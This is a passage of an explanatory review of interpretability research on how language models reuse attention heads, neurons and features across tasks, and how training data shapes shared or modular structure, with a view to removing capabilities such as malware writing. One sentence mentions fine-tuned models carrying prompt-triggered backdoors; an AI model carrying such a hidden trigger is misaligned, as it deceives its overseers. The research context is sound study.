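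Differences in how these models process images and text may also explain why they usually perform worse on images. Image patches became more similar to the corresponding text in later layers, but by then the model had already moved much of their information to the question and answer tokens. To test this, the team copied activations for image patches from later layers into earlier ones. With the best choice of layers, accuracy on images rose by an average of 4.6 percentage points, closing about a third of the gap with text. Doing the same with text prompts usually helped less, so the gain probably doesn't come from the extra processing alone.

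## Components that many tasks reuse

A model uses largely different components to count bananas in a list and in a picture, even though the task is the same. But two tasks that look unrelated can depend on mostly the same attention heads. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) reports an early example in GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019.

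### Choosing a name and choosing a colour

In the first task, the model has to supply the missing name in the sentence about John and Mary. In the second, Colored Objects, the prompt lists a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and the model has to give the colour of the pencil. The sentences have little in common, but both tasks require the model to detect a repeated word and use it to select which earlier word to copy.

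Merullo and colleagues traced both circuits with path patching, a form of activation patching that measures a head's effect on one chosen later component while blocking its effects through all others. In both tasks, early heads detect the repeated word and late heads, the name movers of the earlier example, copy the answer. The tasks differ in the middle step. The name task uses "inhibition heads" to steer the movers away from the repeated name, which leaves the other one, while "content gatherer heads" in the colour task pass on which object the question is about.

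The team kept the 2% most important heads at each stage. Of the 32 heads in at least one circuit, 25 (78%) were in both. The other seven were three inhibition heads and a head that lowers the score of the repeated name, which only the name task used, and three content gatherers, which only the colour task used. Some circuits overlap much less. Merullo and colleagues point out that in GPT-2 Small, the circuit other researchers found for judging which number is greater has essentially no heads in common with the circuit for names.

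GPT-2 Medium got 49.6% of the colour questions right, although it always answered with one of the three colours in the question. The three inhibition heads were active, but they spread their signal over all the colours, including the right one. When the team made these heads and the score-lowering head divide their attention equally between the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7% with no new mistakes. Changing only the inhibition heads raised it to 81.5%, and changing only the score-lowering head raised it to 78.1%.

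These gains are less impressive than they look, because pointing the heads to the wrong colours gives the model the answer. The score-lowering head demotes whatever it attends to, so its part of the improvement is almost automatic. The mover heads provide better evidence because the team didn't alter them. After the team changed the inhibition heads, the mover heads attended less to the wrong colours, and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. The inhibition heads can therefore perform the same function for colours as for names, which is reuse in the strict sense, although the model doesn't use them that way without intervention.

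### How to extract a task and add it to another prompt

Researchers can also change which task a model performs with a task vector, an activation that represents the task rather than a particular answer, like the ones Luo and colleagues moved from text to images. They extract it by running the model on many prompts that set the same task with different content, then averaging the activations at a chosen position. Averaging removes most of what is specific to each prompt.

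A function vector is a version built from attention heads. Researchers choose a few heads that matter for the task and add up their average outputs:

*v* = *ō*<sub>1</sub> + *ō*<sub>2</sub> + …

Here *ō<sub>i</sub>* is the average output of head *i* over prompts such as "hot: cold, tall: short, big:". Adding *v* to the residual stream while the model processes only "fast:" makes the model more likely to answer "slow". The vector doesn't contain the word "slow", so later components still have to find the antonym. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes function vectors as triggering a task without performing it.

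Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, provide a well-controlled example. Their prompts state three facts about a small network of arrows. Suppose Fact 1 is that the arrow from A to B is present, and Fact 2 is that the arrow from B to C is absent. The question "Is the edge in Fact 1 present?" then has the answer "true", and the same question about Fact 2 has the answer "false". The task vector is

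Δ = average *h* when the question is about Fact 2 − average *h* when it is about Fact 1

where *h* is the activation at an early layer, from the position of the fact's number in the question onwards. For these averages, they used only networks in which both questions have the same answer, so Δ can't simply be a push towards "true" or "false".

They then left the written question unchanged and replaced *h* with *h* + Δ, or with *h* − Δ to switch in the other direction. Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B answered the question about the other fact in all 512 prompts where the two questions had different answers. In the 512 prompts where both questions had the same answer, the models still answered correctly. Random edits at the same layer changed none of the answers.

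### Heads that put the task into words

A prompt can present the same task as an instruction ("The capital city of Japan is") or as examples ("England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:"). Yang and colleagues cite earlier work that extracted function vectors from both kinds of prompt and found that they came from mostly different heads. That would suggest the two kinds of prompt use separate mechanisms, so Yang and colleagues looked for components they share.

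Yang and colleagues applied the logit lens to the output of one head at a time. For both prompts about Japan, the output of head 25 in layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was closest to words like "cities" and "towns", which describe the kind of answer the task needs but not the answer itself. They call heads like this lexical task heads. Across 17 simple tasks, an average of 73% of a task's lexical task heads were shared between prompts that gave instructions and prompts that gave examples.

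A head counts as a lexical task head if, in at least 10% of the prompts, one of the ten words closest to its output is on a list of words describing the task. That is a low bar, and the patching results are more convincing. The team averaged the heads' outputs over prompts of one style and copied them into bare prompts such as "Japan:", which don't mention a task. This recovered between 10% and 90% of the model's performance, depending on the task, and the outputs had similar effects whichever style they came from. Outputs from a related task, naming a country's currency, did not have the same effect, although the two tasks share some lexical heads.

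The lexical heads also help explain why a prompt's wording affects accuracy so much. Llama's accuracy on antonyms varied by up to a factor of four between prompts that asked for the same thing. Prompts that failed tended to activate these heads more weakly. Replacing the heads' weak outputs with amplified ones from successful prompts corrected some failures.

Head 25 in layer 16 also appears when the task is to name a product's manufacturer, but its output is then closest to "companies". Ablating the head would remove its signal from both tasks. A list of heads would show complete overlap, even though this head sends different information in each task.

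### The same heads in different roles

Mohapatra and Bassett measured how an attention head's role changes when only the question changes. They gave five models (1.5 to 14 billion parameters) the same facts about arrows, then asked either whether there is a path from A to B to C or whether there is a direct arrow from A to C. For each question, they changed the output of one head by a fixed amount and measured how later components responded.

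In Falcon-H1-1.5B, the same nudge affected one later head more than twice as strongly in the direct-arrow task as in the path task. Its effect on a head in between nearly disappeared. The other models also showed changes, but between different pairs of components.

The task vector from the earlier experiment produced a larger change of role. Before the edit, the two heads that the team followed in each model, Gemma and Qwen, responded mainly to Fact 1. After it, they responded mainly to Fact 2, whose share of their response rose by 79 and 97 percentage points in Gemma and by 69 and 92 points in Qwen. Yet restoring either head to its original output undid less than 2% of the edit's effect on the answer, so neither head determines the task by itself, and its role depends on the state of the rest of the network.

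Mohapatra and Bassett also used nudges to predict how one head would respond when an earlier head's output changed. Using measurements made under the current task, rather than an average over both tasks, reduced the prediction error by 53.6% in Gemma but only 5.0% in Qwen.

They suggest that such measurements could guide edits that change one behaviour and preserve others. This is plausible, but writing malware is a much broader capability than answering questions about three arrows. More immediately, someone who measures a head's effect in the task they want to remove learns little about its effect in the tasks they want to keep.

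### Does a circuit belong to its task?

Two tasks might share heads because they use the same method, or because the model needs those heads for almost everything. High overlap between the two circuits doesn't show which explanation is right, so Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested whether a task's circuit matters more for that task than for others.

They used base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, along with Qwen3 4B. The six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, the task about two names, a multiple-choice question about colours, and the easy and hard parts of ARC, a set of school science questions. For 1,000 examples of each task, they estimated the importance of every component (each attention head and each whole MLP layer). They defined a task's circuit as the components that ranked in the top 10% in at least half of its examples.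 They then repeated the analysis with individual MLP neurons in place of components.

To measure consistency, they calculated how much of each example's list the task's circuit covers. To measure specificity, they ablated circuits and tested the model on 200 new examples of each task. Let *D*(*A*, *B*) be the loss of accuracy on task *A* after ablating the circuit for task *B*. The specificity gap for *A* is

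*D*(*A*, *A*) − average of *D*(*A*, *B*) over the other five tasks

If ablating the addition circuit lowered the addition score by 60 points and ablating the other circuits lowered it by an average of 58, the gap would be only 2 points. The table shows the results for EAP-IG and RelP, two fast approximations of activation patching.

| Unit and method | Median share of an example's list covered by the circuit | Average specificity gap |
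|---|---|---|
| Components, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Components, RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits made of components (attention heads and MLPs) are stable from one example to the next, but ablating another task's circuit hurts performance on a task almost as much as ablating the task's own. For most tasks, ablating the task's circuit still does more damage than ablating a random set with the same number of heads and MLPs, so these components matter, but they matter for nearly every task.

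Part of the overlap between tasks follows from the size of the units. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, including 26 MLPs, and its circuits under EAP-IG consisted almost entirely of MLPs. The top 10% is about 23 components. If all 23 are MLPs, any two tasks' lists must share at least 20, however different the tasks are. Each MLP in these models also contains thousands of neurons, so ablating a whole one removes whatever each task needed from it.

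In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits that EAP-IG identified for the six tasks had 17 components in common. Fourteen were MLPs, half of those in the model, and three were attention heads. One head attended 7.9 times as much to the marker at the start of the text as to the rest of the prompt. The other two attended to the words that mattered for each task. Li and Subramani take this as preliminary evidence of general-purpose components, but they did not analyse what the 14 MLPs do.

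They also ablated the components that belonged to only one circuit in a pair. These components were mostly no more task-specific, and ablating them harmed other tasks at least as much as their own. Addition was the exception, since ablating its unshared components removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. So some components can serve mainly one task, even in a model where most circuits overlap.

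Neuron circuits were much more specific, and hardly overlapped except between the two halves of ARC. This fits a finding, cited by Mohapatra and Bassett, that tasks in the same cognitive domain share more neurons than tasks in different domains. Ablating the neurons for the name task left accuracy on that task unchanged, so that circuit failed the test. Circuits built from sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-2-2B were about as specific as those built from neurons, and only slightly more consistent.

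Because consistency is low, ablating only the neurons that recur across 1,000 examples of a dangerous task would leave intact about 96% of the important neurons in a typical example. The damage was often large anyway, but it would be risky to assume that the capability was gone.

The measured overlap between circuits can depend more on the method used to find them than on which tasks are compared. EAP-IG and RelP produced component circuits for the same task with an overlap of 0.23, where 1 means identical. Under EAP-IG alone, the circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56.

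Li and Subramani criticise Merullo and colleagues for treating common components as evidence of a common algorithm. This criticism applies to the 78% figure, but less to the repair experiment, where the inhibition heads affected the mover heads in the specific way predicted from the name task. The 78% figure also covers only attention heads, so large MLPs can't have inflated it.

### One neuron for two Johns

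Many neurons seem to respond to unrelated inputs, which makes them an awkward unit for this kind of analysis. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study published by Anthropic, argue that this impression comes from looking only at what activates a neuron. They also looked at what the neuron adds to the residual stream, which is

*a* × *w*

where *w* is a fixed vector for each neuron, and *a* is its activation, which depends on the prompt and can be negative. A neuron can therefore respond to very different prompts, but it always writes along the same line.

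In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, neuron 2,760 in layer 28 helps the model name the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron adds "John" in both of these seemingly unrelated tasks. An automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't include the name.

This is reuse, because the neuron has the same function for both facts. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. That favours reuse over superposition as the explanation for neurons that respond to unrelated inputs. However, the figure depends on how the researchers interpret a neuron's output and which concepts they consider unrelated.

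Superposition may still be common elsewhere in the model. The neurons far outnumber the dimensions of the residual stream, so even if every neuron had one clear meaning, the representation of "John" could overlap with an unrelated one in the stream. Editing a single neuron would avoid this problem better than projecting out a direction, because it leaves the other neurons' contributions in place.

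The John neuron may also help explain why neuron circuits vary so much between examples. A question about a different tool or author needs a different name, and probably different neurons, even though the task is the same. Ablating the John neuron also wouldn't necessarily remove either fact. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

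Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, a company that studies the inside of neural networks, goes further. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition. The best-known example is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, Cammarata now attributes this to a V-shaped outline that both share. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, he treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate halves. He estimated that nearly 90% of these halves have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained.

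Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and the definition does matter. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to the essay, includes a neuron for Colorado that in rare cases is used for "tornado" instead. That might count as one job, since the words have similar endings, or as two unrelated ones. Either way, ablating the neuron to remove knowledge of one could also affect the other.

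In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap compared the neurons of fine-tuned models with those of the original versions. They conclude that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons had already acquired during the original training. Some of the models they studied had a backdoor, which makes a model behave differently when a trigger appears in the prompt. A behaviour added by fine-tuning may therefore depend on neurons that older capabilities also need.

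## Evidence that different kinds of task use different neurons

Li and Subramani found that a task usually depends much more on its own neurons than on those of other tasks, but they tested only six tasks, in models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger case that different kinds of task use different neurons. It compares 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters.

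### Comparing 46 tasks in four domains

Han and colleagues grouped their tasks into language (such as subject-verb agreement), formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning (such as whether an object floats) and social reasoning (such as how someone feels after losing a competition). Neuroscientists associate each of these domains with a separate network in the human brain.

Each task consists of minimal pairs, which are two nearly identical prompts with different answers, such as "132 − 129 =" and "130 − 129 =". The team kept only pairs in which the model answered both prompts correctly. They then scored every MLP neuron with attribution patching, the approximation of activation patching that Brinkmann and colleagues used for grammatical features:

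score = (*z*<sub>original</sub> − *z*<sub>alternative</sub>) × *g*

Here *z* is the neuron's activation just before the answer, and *g* is the gradient of the model's preference between the two answers. If a neuron's activation is 3 in the first prompt and 1 in the second, and *g* is 0.5, its score is 1. A neuron scores high only if its activation differs between the prompts and affects the answer.

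The team added up each neuron's scores across all the pairs in a task and kept the top 0.1% of neurons, between 1,311 and 2,523 per model. They measured overlap as Brinkmann and colleagues did, dividing the number of neurons on both lists by the number on at least one. The average overlap was 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. If each list has 2,000 neurons, tasks in the same domain share about 460 and tasks in different domains share about 120. All six models showed this pattern. A clustering algorithm given only the overlaps largely reproduced the four domains, scoring 0.78 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance.

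Han and colleagues then tested whether the neurons for one task also affect another task. While the model performed the second task, they replaced the activations of the first task's neurons with the values from the alternative prompt. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the tasks were in the same domain and by 2.5 points when they were in different domains.

| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy drop within the domain | Accuracy drop in other domains |
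|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

The average drop of 25.9 points mostly reflects formal reasoning, which accounts for about two thirds of the same-domain pairs. Giving each domain equal weight lowers the average to 19.1 points. Four of the formal tasks are also near-duplicates that test addition and subtraction with two or three numbers, written in digits or in words, so it is unsurprising that they share neurons. But near-duplicates can't explain the whole pattern, because arithmetic also shared more neurons with code than with physical reasoning. The evidence is weakest for social reasoning, where the difference in damage between domains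 was not statistically significant.

### Neurons that minimal pairs cannot detect

A neuron that has the same activation in both prompts gets a score of zero, however much the model depends on it. For example, a neuron that has an activation of 5 whenever the model has to subtract would score (5 − 5) × *g* = 0 for the pair above. Neurons that detect the task or set the format of the answer would mostly cancel out in the same way. The lists therefore contain neurons that help distinguish one problem from a similar one, and two domains could have separate lists but still use many of the same neurons.

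The main ablation has the same limitation, since replacing an activation of 5 with another 5 changes nothing. Han and colleagues also replaced the activations in Qwen2.5-32B with their average value or with zero. The table shows how much accuracy fell on other tasks in the same domain.

| Domain | Value from the alternative prompt | Average value | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 points | 8.0 points | 6.2 points |
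| Language | 19.6 points | 6.2 points | 8.5 points |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 points | 1.8 points | 3.7 points |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 points | 1.9 points | 1.5 points |

When the neurons were set to an average value or zero, the damage to other domains stayed below one point, so the neurons are still selective. But the effects within each domain were much smaller than with values from the alternative prompt. Han and colleagues explain that those values push the model towards the wrong answer, whereas an average value or zero only removes information. Deleting a capability would also mean removing information, so the smaller figures are probably the better guide.

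These extra ablations still covered only neurons that the minimal pairs had identified, so they don't show what removing the components that both prompts use would do. The team also left out the effect of ablating a task's neurons on that same task, because some damage was inevitable. The results therefore show how far the damage spreads to other tasks, but not how completely the ablation removes the targeted ability.

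### How much overlap to expect by chance

An overlap of 3.0% between domains sounds close to zero, but it is far more than chance would produce. If two lists each contain a random fraction *p* of a model's neurons, they share about *p*² of the network and together cover 2*p* − *p*². The expected overlap is

*p*² / (2*p* − *p*²) = *p* / (2 − *p*)

Two random lists, each containing 0.1% of the neurons, have an expected overlap of about 0.05%. The top 0.1% of neurons for tasks in different domains overlap about 60 times as much.

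The important neurons are concentrated in the middle to late layers, which makes chance overlap more likely. If every list came from the same fifth of the network, the expected overlap would be 0.25%, and the observed 3.0% would still be 12 times as high. Chance alone would produce 3.0% only if every list came from the same 1.7% of neurons, or about one layer of a 64-layer model. So the domains do have neurons in common. Some of these neurons may simply have a large effect on almost any output, so the overlap doesn't necessarily mean that two domains share a particular computation.

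The contrast between domains also depends on the length of the lists. The last column below applies the formula above, assuming the neurons are spread evenly across the network.

| Neurons on each list | Overlap within domains | Overlap between domains | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 0.03% |
| Top 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 0.05% |
| Top 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 0.5% |
| Top 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 2.6% |

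Tasks in the same domain overlap 5.4 times as much as tasks in different domains when the lists are shortest, but only 1.4 times as much when they are longest. Han and colleagues attribute the drop partly to longer lists including weaker, less specialised neurons, and partly to any two long lists overlapping more. The two explanations are hard to separate. For example, if the top 5% of neurons for every task came from the same half of the network, the overlap expected by chance would be 5.3% instead of 2.6%.

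Ablating more neurons in Qwen2.5-32B made the damage less selective. Going from the top 0.1% to the top 5% increased the average damage within a domain from 18.3 to 43.0 points, but it also increased the damage to other domains from 2.0 to 16.6 points.

### Do the neurons represent a topic or a kind of reasoning?

Tasks in the same domain tend to use similar words. For instance, social tasks mention people and feelings, while physical tasks mention objects and materials. The neurons might therefore reflect a prompt's topic rather than the reasoning it requires.

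Han and colleagues repeated the analysis in GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters and can't do most of the tasks. It answered both prompts correctly in 77% of the language pairs but in only 3–9% of the pairs in the other domains, where chance is 25%. Tasks in the same domain still overlapped 2.7 times as much as tasks in different domains. Without the language tasks, however, the ratio fell to 1.6 and was only borderline significant. They conclude that the separation between kinds of reasoning appears only in models that can do the reasoning.

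This shows that the datasets do not produce the full pattern in every model. But GPT-2 small has only about 37,000 MLP neurons, so the top 0.1% is about 37 neurons. A large model presumably also has richer representations of topics such as emotions and materials, and these could produce clusters that GPT-2 lacks even if the neurons in them play no part in reasoning.

A second control compared the prompts directly using four measures of similarity, from shared vocabulary to sentence meaning. The best of these reproduced the four domains with a score of 0.39, compared with 0.78 for neuron overlap. Being in the same domain still predicted neuron overlap after accounting for this similarity. The effect was 0.14 standard deviations when controlling for sentence meaning and 0.38–0.47 with the other measures. Similar meaning therefore probably explains a good part of the pattern, but not all of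 it.

Similar answers could explain some of the rest. The scores come from the position just before the answer, but the similarity measures cover only the prompts. Most arithmetic tasks and many code tasks require a number, so neurons that help write numbers could appear on many of the formal-reasoning lists. Such neurons would be like the one that adds "John" in questions about both software and the Gospels.

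### The LLM Language Network

*The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) used a localizer, a method from brain imaging, to look for units specialised for language in 18 models. The team compared each unit's activity on real sentences with its activity on random lists of words, and selected the units with the largest difference. Removing those units made the models drastically worse at language tasks, while removing random units did not. According to EPFL, the university where most of the team works, the models could no longer produce coherent text.

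The team also looked for units that support mathematical reasoning and theory of mind, the ability to reason about what other people believe. Removing these units affected performance on the relevant tests in some models but not in others.

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, argue that outlier neurons may explain even the language result. In some models, a few neurons have activations up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer. A method that looks for large differences in activation is likely to select these outliers, and models depend on them so heavily that storing their values less precisely can severely impair the model. A random sample of neurons is a poor control because it would contain few outliers.

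A larger follow-up also casts doubt on the method, at least for reasoning. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 language models and 5 that also accept images. It compared activity on ten stories about false beliefs with activity on ten about misleading photographs to find theory-of-mind units, and compared hard sums with easy ones to find maths units.

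Setting the top 1% of units to zero did not do significantly more damage than removing random units or the least active ones. On one maths test, removing the least active units did more harm than removing the most active. Removing the maths units also harmed theory-of-mind performance more than removing the theory-of-mind units did. Jamaa and colleagues suggest that broader sets of examples might help. Their findings do not directly undermine those of Han and colleagues, whose scores also reflect how much a neuron influences the answer.

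### Circuits for grammar and circuits for reasoning

*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) distinguishes formal linguistic competence (getting the form of language right) from functional competence (using language to reason, recall facts or achieve other goals). Hanna and colleagues tested whether models separate the two, using five formal and five functional tasks in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. For each task, they found the smallest set of connections between attention heads and MLPs that preserved at least 85% of the model's performance.

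The median overlap between circuits was 15% for two formal tasks, 11% for two functional tasks, and 11% for one of each. These circuits provide little evidence of a common language network separate from everything else. Hanna and colleagues also found that every MLP was in every circuit. When they excluded the connections common to all the tasks, the circuits shrank by at least half, but the median overlap fell only from 11% to 10%.

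The overlap between language tasks is similar to the 9.9% that Han and colleagues found. The two studies disagree mainly on how much language tasks share with other tasks, which was 11% in one study and 1.0% in the other. They used models of different sizes and chose different tasks, and one compared connections between large components while the other compared individual neurons.

Hanna and colleagues also tested whether one task's circuit could perform another task. They kept the circuit intact, fed everything outside it activations from a misleading prompt, and calculated

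*F* = (*m*<sub>circuit</sub> − *m*<sub>misled</sub>) / (*m*<sub>full</sub> − *m*<sub>misled</sub>)

where *m*<sub>full</sub> is the full model's performance and *m*<sub>misled</sub> is its performance on the misleading prompt. An *F* of 1 means that the circuit performs the task as well as the full model, and 0 means that it does not help at all.

The median score was 0.11 between formal tasks and 0.14 between functional tasks, but only 0.01 to 0.05 between the two groups. When the team clustered the tasks by these scores, the formal tasks formed their own group. This separation was clearer when the team built the circuits from whole components or from individual dimensions of a component's output.

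The result supports some separation between grammar and reasoning, but a circuit typically recovered only 11–14% of the performance even on another task in the same group. Han and colleagues object that the functional category combines several different abilities. That could explain why functional tasks overlap so little with one another, but not why formal tasks also overlap so little.

### Groups of features and neurons that work together

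Researchers can also look for modules without choosing tasks in advance. In *The Connectome of a Large Language Model*, Deng and Jin used transcoders with 16,384 features per layer to examine two small Gemma 3 models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. They ran a million tokens of educational web text through the models and linked features that tended to be active together. The resulting networks contained modular communities, but also hubs, which are features linked to many others. Deng and Jin report quantitative parallels with networks in the cerebral cortex.

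Features can be active together just because their topics often appear together, as "doctor" and "hospital" do. Co-activation therefore can't show that a community of features carries out a computation, or that removing it would leave the model's other abilities intact.

Deng, Hu and colleagues, in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, identified and intervened on groups of features for concepts, such as countries, and for relations, such as "capital city". Ablating either kind of group changed the model's answers in predictable ways, and amplifying one produced answers to a different question. Combining a country group with a relation group changed both parts of the answer at once. The parts of this task can therefore be both modular and reusable, because the same "capital city" features can work with different countries.

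*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) reports thousands of small groups of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that support computations such as grammatical agreement, copying and arithmetic. On 10.3% of new prompts, a group of at most 128 neurons passed tests of both necessity and sufficiency within at least one layer. This is good evidence that such groups exist, but the method found no group that passed on the remaining prompts.

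### How reuse and modularity can both be true

The measured overlap between tasks depends partly on the size of the units, as in Li and Subramani's experiments. Each MLP in Llama-3.1-70B has 28,672 neurons. If two tasks depend on separate sets of 100 neurons in the same MLP, their overlap is zero when researchers count neurons and 100% when they count MLPs. The finding that every circuit includes every MLP is therefore compatible with the finding that tasks in different domains share few of their most important neurons.

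The cut-off matters for a similar reason. A short list of neurons emphasises what is distinctive about a task, while a longer one includes more neurons that help with many tasks. Merullo and colleagues found reuse in attention heads, which Han and colleagues did not analyse. Mohapatra and Bassett showed that even when two tasks use the same head, it can respond to different facts and affect later components differently.

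How easily a capability can be isolated also depends on its breadth. Adding numbers is a narrow task, but writing malware requires language, formal reasoning and knowledge of computer systems, so it probably depends on neurons from several domains. Low overlap between those domains would not make malware writing easy to isolate.

The abilities that a developer most wants to protect may be in the same domain as the dangerous one. For example, a developer who removes a model's ability to write malware would want to keep its ordinary programming ability. In Qwen2.5-32B, ablating the neurons for one formal-reasoning task lowered accuracy on the other formal-reasoning tasks by an average of 6 to 33 points, depending on the method. The separation between formal and social reasoning does not reduce that damage.

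## Whether broad training data causes sharing and entanglement

Almost all the language models discussed so far learned from broad data, so comparing them can't show how that breadth affects whether capabilities share components. Some of these models' capabilities do share components, while others are largely separate. To isolate the effect of breadth, researchers have to vary the training data and check whether the model's internal structure changes. A few have done this, mostly in small models and mostly by varying languages rather than subjects.

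### From broad data to entanglement in five steps

The case for breadth as a cause of entanglement runs as follows:

1. Open-ended data contains the same sub-problems again and again. Physics papers, recipes and invoices all involve arithmetic, and texts in every language mention capital cities.
2. One solution to a recurring sub-problem takes up less of a network's capacity than several separate solutions.
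3. Training therefore favours reuse.
4. The network's capacity is still limited, which adds superposition.
5. Reuse and superposition together leave capabilities entangled.

The claim that networks reuse solutions because reuse takes less capacity needs the most support. Training adjusts weights to reduce prediction errors, and it is not obvious why this would lead a network with spare capacity to reuse anything. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, offer two arguments that could support the claim. One is that each additional task rules out some internal representations that would have worked without it. The other is that deep networks tend to find simple solutions even when the training objective doesn't reward simplicity, and one solution used in ten places is presumably simpler than ten solutions.

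Only the argument from simplicity bears directly on reuse. Suppose a network can be set up in 1,000 ways, and each task works in a random 10% of them. About 100 set-ups can then handle one task, 10 can handle two, and one can handle three. But that last set-up could still handle each task in a separate compartment, with no reuse between them.

The role of capacity is also less clear than the argument suggests. If limited capacity forces networks to reuse components, small models should share the most. *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (2025) starts from a similar hypothesis, that limited capacity makes multilingual models develop shared representations instead of separate ones. But Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more features between languages than a smaller model did, and Gidi and colleagues found no consistent relationship between size and sharing. Huh and colleagues also expect larger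 models to be more likely to reach a common representation, although they mean one common to different models.

### When two languages merge and when they stay apart

In *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025) tested what makes a network reuse its knowledge across languages by changing one property of the data at a time. They trained transformers of about 2 million parameters on invented facts, such as the city where Alice Brown was born. Two synthetic languages expressed these facts in different sentence templates but used the same names for people, cities and years. Some facts appeared in both languages and the rest in only one. The researchers then tested whether a model could complete the single-language facts in the other language.

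The models recalled more than 99% of facts in the original language. In the other language, accuracy ranged from 40% to 100%, depending on the training data. To measure how far a model had merged the two languages, the team compared its activations just before the answer:

unification score = average of sim(*X*, *Y*) / sim(*X*, *X*)

Here *X* and *Y* are the activations for one fact in each language, and sim is their average cosine similarity. If a fact's activations have a similarity of 0.8 within one language and 0.6 across the two, the ratio is 0.75. Across training runs, the score correlated at 0.97 with accuracy in the other language. Models that transferred poorly went through an early phase in which sentences clustered by language rather than by meaning.

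Two properties of the data largely decided the outcome. The first is informativeness, or how much knowing the language reduces uncertainty about the answer. Suppose Madrid and Bern are equally common overall, but 80% of the facts in one language involve Madrid and 80% in the other involve Bern. Knowing the language then reduces the uncertainty about the city from 1 bit to 0.72 bits. A model can therefore make fewer errors by recognising the language, even before it has learned any facts. When Blum and colleagues added new facts in a way that exaggerated such differences, transfer was consistently worse than when they added the same facts in a way that evened them out.

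The second property is extractability, or how easily a model can tell which language it is reading. With whole words as tokens, a single word was enough to identify the language. Splitting the text into characters made the language harder to recognise, and transfer improved. Writing one language in capitals made the languages easier to tell apart again, and transfer got worse.

Whether the models merged the languages depended on the statistics of the data, not on capacity. The models within each comparison were of similar size, learned the same facts and recalled them almost perfectly in the original language. Adding more sentence templates improved transfer, but ten times as many facts or ten times as much training did not.

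The team also compared gradients, which relate more directly to entanglement. Let *g<sub>A</sub>* and *g<sub>B</sub>* be the gradients for the same fact in languages A and B. A small training step of size η that makes the model worse at the fact in A changes its error in B by approximately

Δ*L<sub>B</sub>* ≈ η *g<sub>A</sub>*·*g<sub>B</sub>*

If the gradients are at right angles, B is unaffected, but if they point in similar directions, the model starts to lose the fact in both languages. A unification score computed from gradients correlated with transfer at 0.94. So in these models, merging the languages coincided with entanglement in the weights.

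Real open-ended data states many facts in many different wordings, which should encourage merging. But Greek text is instantly recognisable by its script and mentions Athens more often than Spanish text does, and such differences should encourage separation. Four open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters tended to give answers more consistent with their English ones in languages that share more tokens with English, with an average correlation of 0.69.

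The synthetic languages were sets of templates and lacked the structural differences between real languages. The tests covered only single facts, not reasoning from one fact to another.

### Changing the mix of languages

In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained four 12-layer models of about 178 million parameters on web text in English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. The share of English varied from 20% to 90% across the models, and the other languages split the rest equally. The team also trained a model on only the four non-English languages.

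The team trained cross-layer transcoders on these models and measured how evenly each feature was active across languages. They used the entropy formula that Tang and colleagues applied to neurons, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. In every mixture, features were most multilingual in the middle layers and more language-specific at both ends. The model without English followed the same pattern, with a peak in layers 5 and 6. A model therefore does not need a dominant language, English or any other, to develop shared middle layers.

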